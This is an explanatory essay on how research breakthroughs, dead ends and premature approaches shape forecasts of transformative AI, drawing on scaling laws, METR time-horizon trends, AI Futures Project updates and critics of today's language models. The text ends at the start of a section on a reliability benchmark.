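# How research dead ends and breakthroughs affect timelines to transformative AI

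## What breakthroughs and dead ends are, and how they move a forecast

Artificial intelligence (AI) research advances partly by putting more resources into methods that already work and partly by finding new methods. Anyone who forecasts when AI will transform the economy therefore has to guess how many discoveries are still missing and how much time researchers will lose on ideas that fail. These guesses differ widely, and forecasts of when the most advanced AI will arrive have ranged from 2027 to some time after 2100.

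One common milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky (2016) defined the term in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. AI would qualify, for instance, if it could do most of the world's full-time jobs of 2016 unaided, at roughly the cost of human workers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, is a stricter standard. An AI that could only do science would not be general, but it could be transformative if its discoveries led to a change that large. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, says most people who hear the definition picture too small a change, perhaps because they have heard so much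 about a "fourth industrial revolution". Muehlhauser plotted six measures of human empowerment and well-being, and the original Industrial Revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone, usually given as probabilities over a range of years. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate coding by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. This forecast has a long tail, with more than fifty years between the 50% and 90% dates, compared with five between the 10% and 50% dates. Long tails often reflect the possibility that AI still needs ideas nobody has had yet. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed forecasts made up to 2022 and found the longest tails in models based on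 historical base rates. Its reviewers thought those very late dates mostly represented futures in which AI needs several unforeseen breakthroughs.

### What goes into a timeline

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from numbers that training adjusts rather than rules that a programmer wrote. A network's architecture is how its parts connect and what each part computes. One architecture, the LSTM, led language modelling before 2017 and reads text one step at a time. Most large language models use another, the transformer. A paradigm is a broader approach to building AI that can include many architectures. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s, most mainstream researchers worked in the symbolic paradigm, writing down knowledge and decision rules for a machine to follow (Hooker, 2020, *The Hardware Lottery*).

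Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes ten trillion trillion operations. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as compute, data and model size grow. In its simplest form, the error that training can remove equals A × C⁻ᵇ, where C is compute and A and b come from experiments. If b is 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute cuts that error by about 11%.

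Better methods and data also reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, a trend called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If new methods make training ten times as efficient, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP performs as well as a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods.

A timeline needs one more input, research effort, because algorithmic progress comes from people and experiments. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how the inputs fit together. METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, and Thomas Kwa, who built the model there, wrote the rate at which software efficiency S improves as

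S′ = R × S^(1−β), where R = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ.

R is research output, L is human labour, f is the share of research tasks that AI already does, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ are below one, so doubling only the researchers or only the computers less than doubles the output. The exponent β represents how ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software has become 100 times as efficient, researchers need ten times their former output to maintain the same percentage growth in efficiency. In Kwa's model, compute was growing 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold at the start of 2026, so effective compute was growing thirteenfold a year. In the median run, AI does 99% of AI research and development by late 2032.

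These equations contain no sudden jumps, but the smooth curve they produce already assumes some supply of new ideas. Kwa expects superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress hits a wall. By a wall, Kwa means that growth in compute and labour slows around 2030, no architectural breakthrough arrives, and laboratories find nothing new worth spending on.

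How fast that supply has been improving AI is uncertain. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guessed in February 2026 that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times today's effective compute and physical compute grows 2.6-fold a year. At Ho's central rate, reaching the milestone takes 2.1 years. Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress, it takes 4.2 years at the low end of his range and 1.4 years at the high end.

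### Three ways a breakthrough moves the date

A breakthrough is a new method or theoretical result that lets AI do much more with the same resources, or do something it could not do before. Reasoning models are a recent example. Developers train them, largely by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), to work through a problem at length before answering. On some benchmarks they were as large an improvement as the transformer, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

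The most familiar effect of a breakthrough is to lower the compute that a capability requires. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), trained LSTMs and modern transformers at a range of sizes and compared their scaling. To match the transformer, an LSTM needed 6.3 times as much compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. This multiple is called the compute-equivalent gain. Such a gain brings a capability's forecast date forward by the time compute would have taken to grow by the same factor. With compute growing 2.6-fold a year, a tenfold gain brings the date forward by about 2.4 years.

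Other breakthroughs remove an obstacle that no realistic amount of compute would have removed. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, gave an example to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). At OpenAI he had worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It was supposed to learn by trial and error, but random clicking hardly ever earned a reward, so it had almost nothing to learn from, and more compute would mostly have produced more random clicking. Developers now build such agents on top of large language models, which can already interpret text and web pages well enough to be useful. Karpathy thinks other obstacles remain, including continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is generally skeptical of claims about the current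 paradigm's limits, also finds that one plausible. If such an obstacle does remain, a forecast that only extrapolates compute will be too early, and the compute trend can't show by how much.

A breakthrough can also raise the pace of research. In Kwa's formula this works through f. When AI does half the research tasks, humans can concentrate on the other half, and effective labour doubles. A change of pace moved one prominent forecast in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). From this they estimated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. All the forecasters now expect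 a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

### How a dead end becomes delay

A dead end is a research direction that absorbs effort but does not lead to the goal, at least with the resources of its time. Most research directions end this way, usually without delaying the goal. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) describes how the United States was backing five ways of making material for an atomic bomb in 1942, each expected to cost about $100 million. One, the centrifuge, proved intractable, and the authorities cancelled its production plant that November. This did not delay the bomb, because the other four routes went ahead.

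A failed approach delays progress when it occupies people or machines that would otherwise work on the step holding up everything else. Suppose transformative AI requires one more idea. Researchers have twelve candidate approaches, exactly one of which works, but they have no idea which. Each takes two years to test, and the field can test three at once. The right approach is equally likely to be in any of the four batches, so researchers find it after 2, 4, 6 or 8 years.

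| How the field searches | Possible waits (years) | Mean wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Three at a time, two-year tests | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |
| Six at a time, two-year tests | 2, 4 | 3 |
| Three at a time, one-year tests | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 |
| Three at a time, two-year tests, failures spotted after six months | 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 | 2.75 |

Eleven of the twelve approaches fail in every row. The field can lose less time to them by searching more broadly, testing faster or recognising failure earlier. Faster testing shortens every test, including the successful one. Recognising failure earlier shortens only the failed tests, so it cannot cut the wait below the two years that the successful test takes.

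Parallel research also has limits. Six teams that pick the same three approaches finish no sooner than three teams would, which is the starting point of *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026). A second copy of a result is worth almost nothing, so extra researchers help only to the extent that someone can divide the work into different useful pieces and combine the results. Experiments also contain steps that must wait for earlier steps, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten each one.

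Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, concluded that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, the best route is very uncertain and prototypes cost little compared with the whole programme. Scherer works through a later example of Nelson's in which an air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40% chance of proving to be a good design, which needs another 20 months and $50 million; a poor one needs another 50 months and $100 million. With a single prototype, the expected time is 58 months and the expected cost is $90 million. Building two at once reduces these to 50.8 months and $88 million, even with the cost of the second prototype included. Scherer adds an option that Nelson left out, which is to build one prototype at a time, dropping each poor one and trying another, up to three in all.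 This is the cheapest plan at $80.4 million but also the slowest at 65.7 months, so a field short of money may have good reason to search slowly.

These savings shrink or disappear if something else takes longer than the search. In the example of the twelve approaches, the computing power needed to use the right one might not exist for six years. Testing three at a time would then give a mean wait of 6.5 years, because the search takes longer than six years only if the right approach is in the last batch. Testing six at a time would give a mean wait of six years. Doubling the number tested at once would therefore save six months, compared with two years before.

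### Dead ends and premature approaches

The researchers in the example never mistake a good approach for a bad one. Suppose instead that they drop the one that works at its six-month check. They get through all twelve in two years, find nothing, and start again with full two-year tests, which take another 5 years on average, for a total of 7. If they make this mistake one time in five, the overall mean wait is 3.6 years, still well below the 5 years that patient testing takes.

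That is generous to them, because they go back at once. In the history of computing, the return has often taken much longer. Charles Babbage designed a programmable machine in 1837 but never built it, partly because its components were hard to make precisely enough. Hooker writes that others rediscovered its main principles about a century later, when electronics made it possible to show that they worked. Neural networks took some three decades to gain wide acceptance, largely because suitable chips were lacking. Even the centrifuge, which looked hopeless in November 1942, later became the preferred way for low-income countries to produce bomb material.

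Calling an approach a "dead end" is therefore a judgement made at a particular time. Some approaches would fail with any resources, while others are premature, meaning that they fail until the computing power, data or other methods they need become available. Karpathy's web agent was premature. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho suggests that reasoning training would also have been premature on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, where it would plausibly have been a waste of time. The two kinds of approach can look exactly alike when they fail. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition architecture from 2017. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use, so either the idea or the hardware could be the reason for their poor results.

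Whether an approach is a permanent dead end or only premature makes a large difference to a forecast. A permanent dead end uses up effort, and researchers still have to find the answer among the remaining approaches. If the approach is premature, they already have the answer, and when it works depends on when the missing ingredient arrives and whether anyone is still paying attention to the approach by then.

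### The main views

Some forecasters think larger training runs and steady improvements in methods and data will lead to transformative AI without any new kind of discovery. Others think today's language models will stall short of it because abilities such as continual learning need ideas that researchers do not yet have. A third view is that one discovery could quickly make AI far more capable, so advanced AI might arrive with little warning from earlier trends.

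## The view that scaling and steady improvement are enough

People who hold this view think discoveries matter but arrive regularly enough for a forecaster to treat them as part of a trend, much as a life insurer can predict next year's claims without knowing who will die. AI's past rate of improvement already reflects the many things researchers tried that failed. If effort and failures continue as before, the rate of improvement should too, and a forecaster doesn't need to know how many ideas are still missing.

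### Computation and the scaling laws

Much of the argument goes back to *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use ever more computation win in the long run. Many chess researchers had tried to build human understanding of the game into their programs, and they were dismayed when massive search beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, statistical methods beat systems that relied on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract.

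Sutton argues that computation gets exponentially cheaper, but a typical research project ends too soon to benefit much. Researchers therefore keep adding human knowledge to their systems, which is the quickest way to improve results within one project. These systems then plateau, and a simpler method that uses far more computation overtakes them. Sutton called the effort to build in human knowledge "a colossal waste of researcher's time". If he is right, forecasters should worry more about the supply of compute than about that of insight.

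The history doesn't show that compute is enough by itself, though. Go programs also needed an effective way to search and a way to learn from self-play which positions were good, and researchers had to find both. Sutton later came to doubt that language models are the right kind of general method.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, or pieces of text. They measured each model's loss, its error in predicting the next token. Loss fell smoothly as model size, data or compute grew, provided the other two weren't limiting the model. Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. When compute was used most efficiently, loss followed a scaling law of the kind described earlier, with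 the exponent b at 0.050. Halving the loss therefore takes roughly a million times the compute. The improvement is small for the compute used, but it is regular enough to be useful for forecasting.

Design details mattered surprisingly little. A 6-layer network came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer network with the same number of parameters. This makes it less likely that progress depends on finding exactly the right shape of transformer. The result doesn't cover replacing the transformer with another architecture, and the comparison with LSTMs by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that such a change can bring large gains.

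A more serious gap is that the formula doesn't show how low the loss must be for AI to do the particular kinds of work people are waiting for. Kaplan and colleagues found that when loss fell on text like the training data, it fell roughly in step on other text, including books and Wikipedia. That is some evidence of general improvement, but it is not enough to support a forecast about jobs.

### Why breakthroughs may already be in the trend

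In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who worked on the scaling paper and now runs Anthropic, calls an idea that makes training more efficient a "compute multiplier", which is another name for the compute-equivalent gain. He wrote that every leading company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and once in a while about 10. His team estimated in 2020 that these ideas together made training 1.68 times more efficient each year, and by 2025 he guessed the figure was about 4 times. Companies spend the savings on training more capable models, so each idea moves them further along the curve.

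A made-up example shows why the mix of small and large advances matters. Suppose progress is fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. If each successful idea gives a 1.2-fold gain, that takes 38 successes, and if one idea in ten succeeds, laboratories will have to try about 380. Luck will typically change the number of successes by about six in either direction, which equals around nine months of progress. If each successful idea instead gives a tenfold gain, three successes are enough, and thirty attempts will produce them on average. Luck will then typically change the result by more than two and a half years of progress.

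Nine in ten ideas fail in both cases, but the forecaster doesn't need to allow for these failures separately because the fourfold rate already reflects them. *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress* gives the example of an aircraft, where engineers work on many parts at once and the largely independent results average out. The assumption of independence is the weak point when this reasoning is applied to AI. If most laboratories are working on variants of one approach, and that approach has a limit, they will all reach it at about the same time, however many there are.

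Amodei applied the trend to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported training cost of about $6 million, and called it "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve". Many people had taken the low cost as a breakthrough, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17% after DeepSeek released a reasoning model built on V3. With costs falling fourfold a year, a model as good as the leading American ones of the year before should by then have cost three to four times less, by his estimate. He thought V3 was about a factor of two worse than those models, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Amodei was writing about a competitor, in an essay defending export controls, and gave the cost of his own company's model only as a few tens of millions of dollars, so outsiders can check his calculation only roughly. He also allowed that companies occasionally start scaling something new, as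 they did with the training behind reasoning models.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has a different reason for expecting smooth progress. In a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could arrive abruptly, Christiano claimed that before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, someone can build a slightly worse one (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). That AI would already be very valuable, so somebody will have built and sold it. Christiano added that large improvements are easier to find in technologies that have had little money spent on them. He estimated that AI research received about $10 billion a year in 2021 and expected something more like trillions before the most dramatic changes. By his argument, the large improvements that are easy to find would be gone by then.

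This gives Christiano an answer to the case of Go, where the program AlphaGo suddenly beat the best human players. In a follow-up conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that rapid progress had been possible because people had invested extremely little in playing Go. Yudkowsky objected that AlphaGo had added only a few new ideas to existing technology and had still broken the trend in playing strength. He was also unsure what to plot to measure AI progress. Christiano suggested the compute needed to do a fixed task, or the quality of results for a fixed budget.

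Christiano's argument also depends on how broadly one defines a field. Many people now work on AI as a whole, but only a handful may be working on a particular approach within it. A jump could come from such an approach without contradicting his claims about well-funded technologies, and it would still make the forecast wrong.

Christiano and Yudkowsky did find one prediction to disagree about, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more (Christiano, *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, 2022). In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached that standard under the same time limits as the human contestants and without tools or internet access (Willison, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math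 Olympiad*, 2025). This is weak evidence for Yudkowsky's theory over Christiano's, because it is a single event to which Yudkowsky gave about twice the probability. It does show that someone who expects smooth progress can still be badly wrong about dates, since Christiano expected the result to come later. He had written in advance that such a result might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%.

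### A trend forecast in practice

Many recent forecasts start from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and times them, then gives the same tasks to AI agents and fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent usually finishes them much faster.

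METR plots these horizons against release dates and fits an exponential, which matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line did. The growth rate depends heavily on the start date used for the fit. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the doubling times below, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
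| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks matters too. With METR's earlier set, the doubling time from 2023 was 165 days.

In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), the AI Futures Project used this trend to revise its forecast of the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, measured at 80% reliability, from three years of human work to one. His median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

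If the horizon grew at a constant exponential rate, ten doublings would take 55 months at the old rate and 40 months at Kokotajlo's new one. Lowering the required horizon from three years to one would save about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at the new rate. The project's more complicated model uses the horizon to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs, then projects how quickly companies will get there as AI itself speeds up the research.

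This procedure doesn't directly test whether an idea is missing. That possibility affects the forecast through the required horizon, which the forecasters admit is their least certain number. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that it isn't clear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. They therefore added other methods, including one that extrapolates how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median guess was that AI made them twice as fast in August 2026, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them twenty times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings and gives a date of May 2028. A third method, using revenue, gave a similar date. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three methods extrapolate recent growth and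 would fail if it stopped.

These forecasters have also checked some of their earlier predictions. *AI 2027*, which the project published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario in which AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the scenario's measurable predictions for 2025 were coming true at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they revised this to about 75%, and by August the project's estimate was 70–90%.

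Some of the measures behind this average differ widely. The scenario predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software problems, by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 104% of the pace predicted by the project's model, or 66% of the pace shown in the graph it originally published, which contained an error.

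So the forecasters overestimated the pace of progress, but by a modest factor, and progress in 2025 didn't stall for lack of a new idea. Their best guess, though they were very unsure, was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. If they were right, much of the year's progress came from something other than larger single training runs, which fits the "steady improvement" half of this view better than the "scaling" half. One year is too short to tell how long either will continue.

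### When the source of a trend runs out

The main objection is that a trend lasts only as long as its inputs keep growing. When Kaplan and colleagues described the scaling laws, they found that returns diminish if the model grows and the dataset doesn't, and that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data. Money can't keep growing at recent rates either. The AI Futures Project noted in April 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was in the range of $10 billion. Three more years of that growth would bring it to $10 trillion, about a third of the annual output of the United States. The supply of electricity, another input, grows much more slowly than Anthropic's revenue has.

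People who expect scaling to be enough reply that the many past claims about its limits have usually been wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. A year later, GPT-4 could say that the object would move. In 2024 many observers thought progress was stalling as the gains from larger models shrank, but then reasoning models appeared. Their training also eased the data shortage, because a model can generate its own solutions to mathematical and programming problems and developers can keep the correct ones.

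This is a good reply to the claim that language models will never learn some particular thing. It is a weaker reply to the objection about money and electricity, because a model that learns something new does not provide more of either. The recovery after 2024 needed a new kind of training, which supports the claim that ideas keep arriving on time but counts against the view that larger models alone are enough.

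Trend forecasters allow for some slowing. At 65% of the scenario's pace, AI would go from automating coding in late 2027 to superintelligence in mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in compute and in the research workforce to slow, and adjusting for this moved those dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. The timing therefore depends heavily on whether AI starts doing a large share of AI research before these inputs run short.

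The clearest evidence against the view would be a long plateau in AI progress while compute and research effort were still growing quickly. If progress stalled only after spending had levelled off, the predicted dates would be wrong, but that wouldn't show that a new idea was needed. Christiano's version would also be less plausible if a little-funded approach suddenly overtook heavily funded ones on work that people already paid a lot for.

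A plateau would take a while to recognise. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range of 170 to 729, so a model could fall one doubling behind the trend without anyone being sure. If the doubling time is four months, a year without progress would leave the time horizon at an eighth of the trend level, which should be unmistakable. joelbkr points out in *Straight lines on graphs* that there are only about twenty effective data points, too few to reliably distinguish a break in the trend from noise.

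AI systems are also approaching the limit of what current tests can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* describes a forecaster's median guess that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. Within weeks of that guess, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. By May, METR warned that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

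Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when automatic tests score it. If horizons on tidy tasks kept doubling while AI stopped getting better at messy ones, the graph would still show steady progress, but the case that AI needs a new idea would be much stronger.

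## The view that today's language models will stall without new ideas

Several of the people who built modern AI think its main method will stop short of human-level intelligence. They accept that language models are useful and will keep improving for a while, but they think these models lack some ability that people have, usually the ability to keep learning, and that more training of the same kind won't provide it. The best known are Yann LeCun, Richard Sutton, François Chollet, Ilya Sutskever and Jerry Tworek. All five have started companies to look for a better method, so they have staked their careers on this view but also need investors to believe it.

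### What each of them thinks is missing

LeCun thinks AI needs an understanding of the physical world that language models lack. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and later left Meta to found AMI Labs. By July 2026 he was calling large language models a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. In Seoul that October, he said nobody had built a robot that can do a job without training, or a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, he thinks next-word prediction works well for programming and mathematics because sequences there are predictable, while most information about the real world is much harder to predict.

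The teenager has also spent about sixteen years watching and handling things before the first driving lesson. That makes the comparison less lopsided, but LeCun wants machines to learn from this kind of experience too. He proposes world models, which predict what will happen next and what an action would change. A program that tries to predict every pixel of a video wastes effort on unpredictable details, such as how each leaf moves. LeCun's networks instead predict a compressed description of the next scene, which can leave out such details. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), he and colleagues at Meta trained one of these networks on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple pick-and-place movements for robot arms in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. That is impressive for so little robot data, though these tasks are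 much simpler than driving a car.

Sutton objects to language models learning from human writing. In *The Bitter Lesson*, he warned researchers against building human knowledge into AI, and models trained on human writing depend heavily on that knowledge. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton* episode, he argued that such a model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what happens when it acts. He has since founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he estimates that language models capture roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed aim to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts, about what a human brain uses.

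They also call synthetic data (training material that AI generates) "a big mistake". They argue that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is an approximation that needs constant updating. This objection is weakest in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the generated answers without simulating the world.

Chollet has said that OpenAI set the field back by drawing so much effort into language models. In his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce a high score. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. His ARC puzzles apply this definition. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the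 rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

Chollet wants AI to express such a rule as a short program and to search for one that fits all the examples. With 50 basic operations, there are about 10¹⁷ programs ten steps long, so he wants a neural network to guess which ones are worth trying. He co-founded a company, Ndea, to work on this. In December 2024, however, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the first version of his own test, ARC, on which GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet accepted that o3 could adapt to new tasks, and he has since released harder versions of the test. He also suggested that o3 was in effect searching for programs, written in ordinary language, as it reasoned. If he is right, a language model was already partly using the method he thought was missing.

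Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In an interview with Patel in November 2025, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. According to *Ilya新模型要来了？* by the Chinese site 机器之心 (2026), he thinks more data, parameters and compute will still bring progress but will hardly repeat the leaps of the past decade, so AI is returning to an age of research. His main complaint is that models generalise far worse than people do. He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and one who practises for 100 and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, but he said today's models are like the first, to an even greater degree.

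SSI hasn't given up on scale. It has raised $7 billion (Globes, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026), and in July 2026 it gained access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin computing platform (SiliconANGLE, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform*, 2026). In late August, several reports said its first model was close to release. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) described a product meant to overcome the limited memory of existing models and adapt to each user in real time. SSI had published no research by then, so outsiders had only Sutskever's reputation to judge it by.

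Tworek's change of mind may be the most informative of the five, because he helped build the method he now finds insufficient. He ran OpenAI's Reasoning Models team and belonged to the core group behind o1 and o3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. He used to think that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. According to *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (机器之心, 2026), he saw instead that researchers designed training tasks around the abilities they wanted and tested models on similar tasks, so scores kept rising. But the gains carried over only partly to the vague and changing problems users brought, and for each new kind of failure, people had to collect examples and train the next version. "If they fail, you get kind of hopeless pretty quickly," he says of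 current models in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*.

He left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who had helped lead pre-training for Google's Gemini models. They want to build the method of learning into the architecture, so that a model can select what to keep from each experience and update itself without damaging what it has already learned. They don't insist on abandoning the transformer.

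### Why more training of the same kind might not be enough

A person starting a new job learns where things are, which colleague to ask and which mistakes not to repeat, and by the end of the year they are much better at the work. A language model starts the same job with far more general knowledge, but its parameters mostly stay fixed after release, so anything it learns on the job has to be stored outside them.

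A model can keep what it learns in its context, the text available to it while it answers. It can pick up a new rule or an unfamiliar piece of software this way without changing any parameters, so the learning does no lasting damage. But the context is limited in size. Tworek gives the example of a programming assistant that periodically has to compress its record of the work and loses detail each time. Written notes help, but they record facts much more easily than skills.

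The alternative is to train the model further on the new experience, which changes its parameters and is called fine-tuning. Because the same parameters support many abilities, an adjustment that reduces the error on this week's work also changes the model's behaviour on everything else, and nothing in this week's data corrects the damage. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A developer can prevent it by mixing in old training data, but then even a small lesson requires an expensive training run.

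Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained a network on a long series of small tasks, each requiring it to tell two kinds of image apart. It got 89% right on early tasks but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a simple linear model. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the network's ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a few of its least useful units. Sutton now says that the ideas behind it make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The experiment is weaker evidence for that than it may seem, because it measured how well a network learns new tasks, and a network could do this perfectly while forgetting all the old ones.

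Even a model that could safely update itself would need to learn from very few examples. Reinforcement learning usually runs many attempts in parallel and compares the results. If a model needs 1,000 attempts to master a task that a company does once a month, learning it on the job would take 83 years. Tworek also points out that a person learning mathematics often reads a definition and thinks about it until it connects with other things, without any reward or repetition. He suspects that the brain uses several learning methods and that reinforcement learning resembles only some of them.

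Anil also criticizes the transformer. Text passes through a fixed number of layers, usually between a few dozen and about a hundred, before the model produces the next word, which limits how many steps of computation can follow one another. Reasoning models get round the limit by writing out intermediate steps, each of which allows another pass, but this is slow and gets more expensive as problems get harder. Other companies are working on the same problem. In Lorica's *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026), Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs Pathway, describes models that reason without putting each step into words. The argument against the transformer is mainly about cost, so cheaper chips could weaken it.

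Reliability matters because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete a hundred steps without an error only 13% of the time. It can recover from many errors by checking its work, but checking helps less if it misreads the screen the same way each time. Poor perception could therefore hold back office work as well as robots.

People who expect scaling to be enough can reasonably reply to most of this that laboratories release new models every few months, trained partly on the failures of the last ones, so the laboratory and its models together do learn after deployment. And if training covers enough different jobs, a new job may never differ much from those the model has already seen. The disagreement then depends on how varied the world's work is. Sutton thinks no amount of training in advance could cover it, and Sutskever's complaint about generalisation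 implies that each gap in a model's abilities will need its own fix, but neither has measured how many gaps there are.

### How the argument fares against recent results

In *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google team (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested reliability directly by giving 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that share the same logic but differ slightly in names, order or layout. The team ran each question six times and used the results to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four versions four times.

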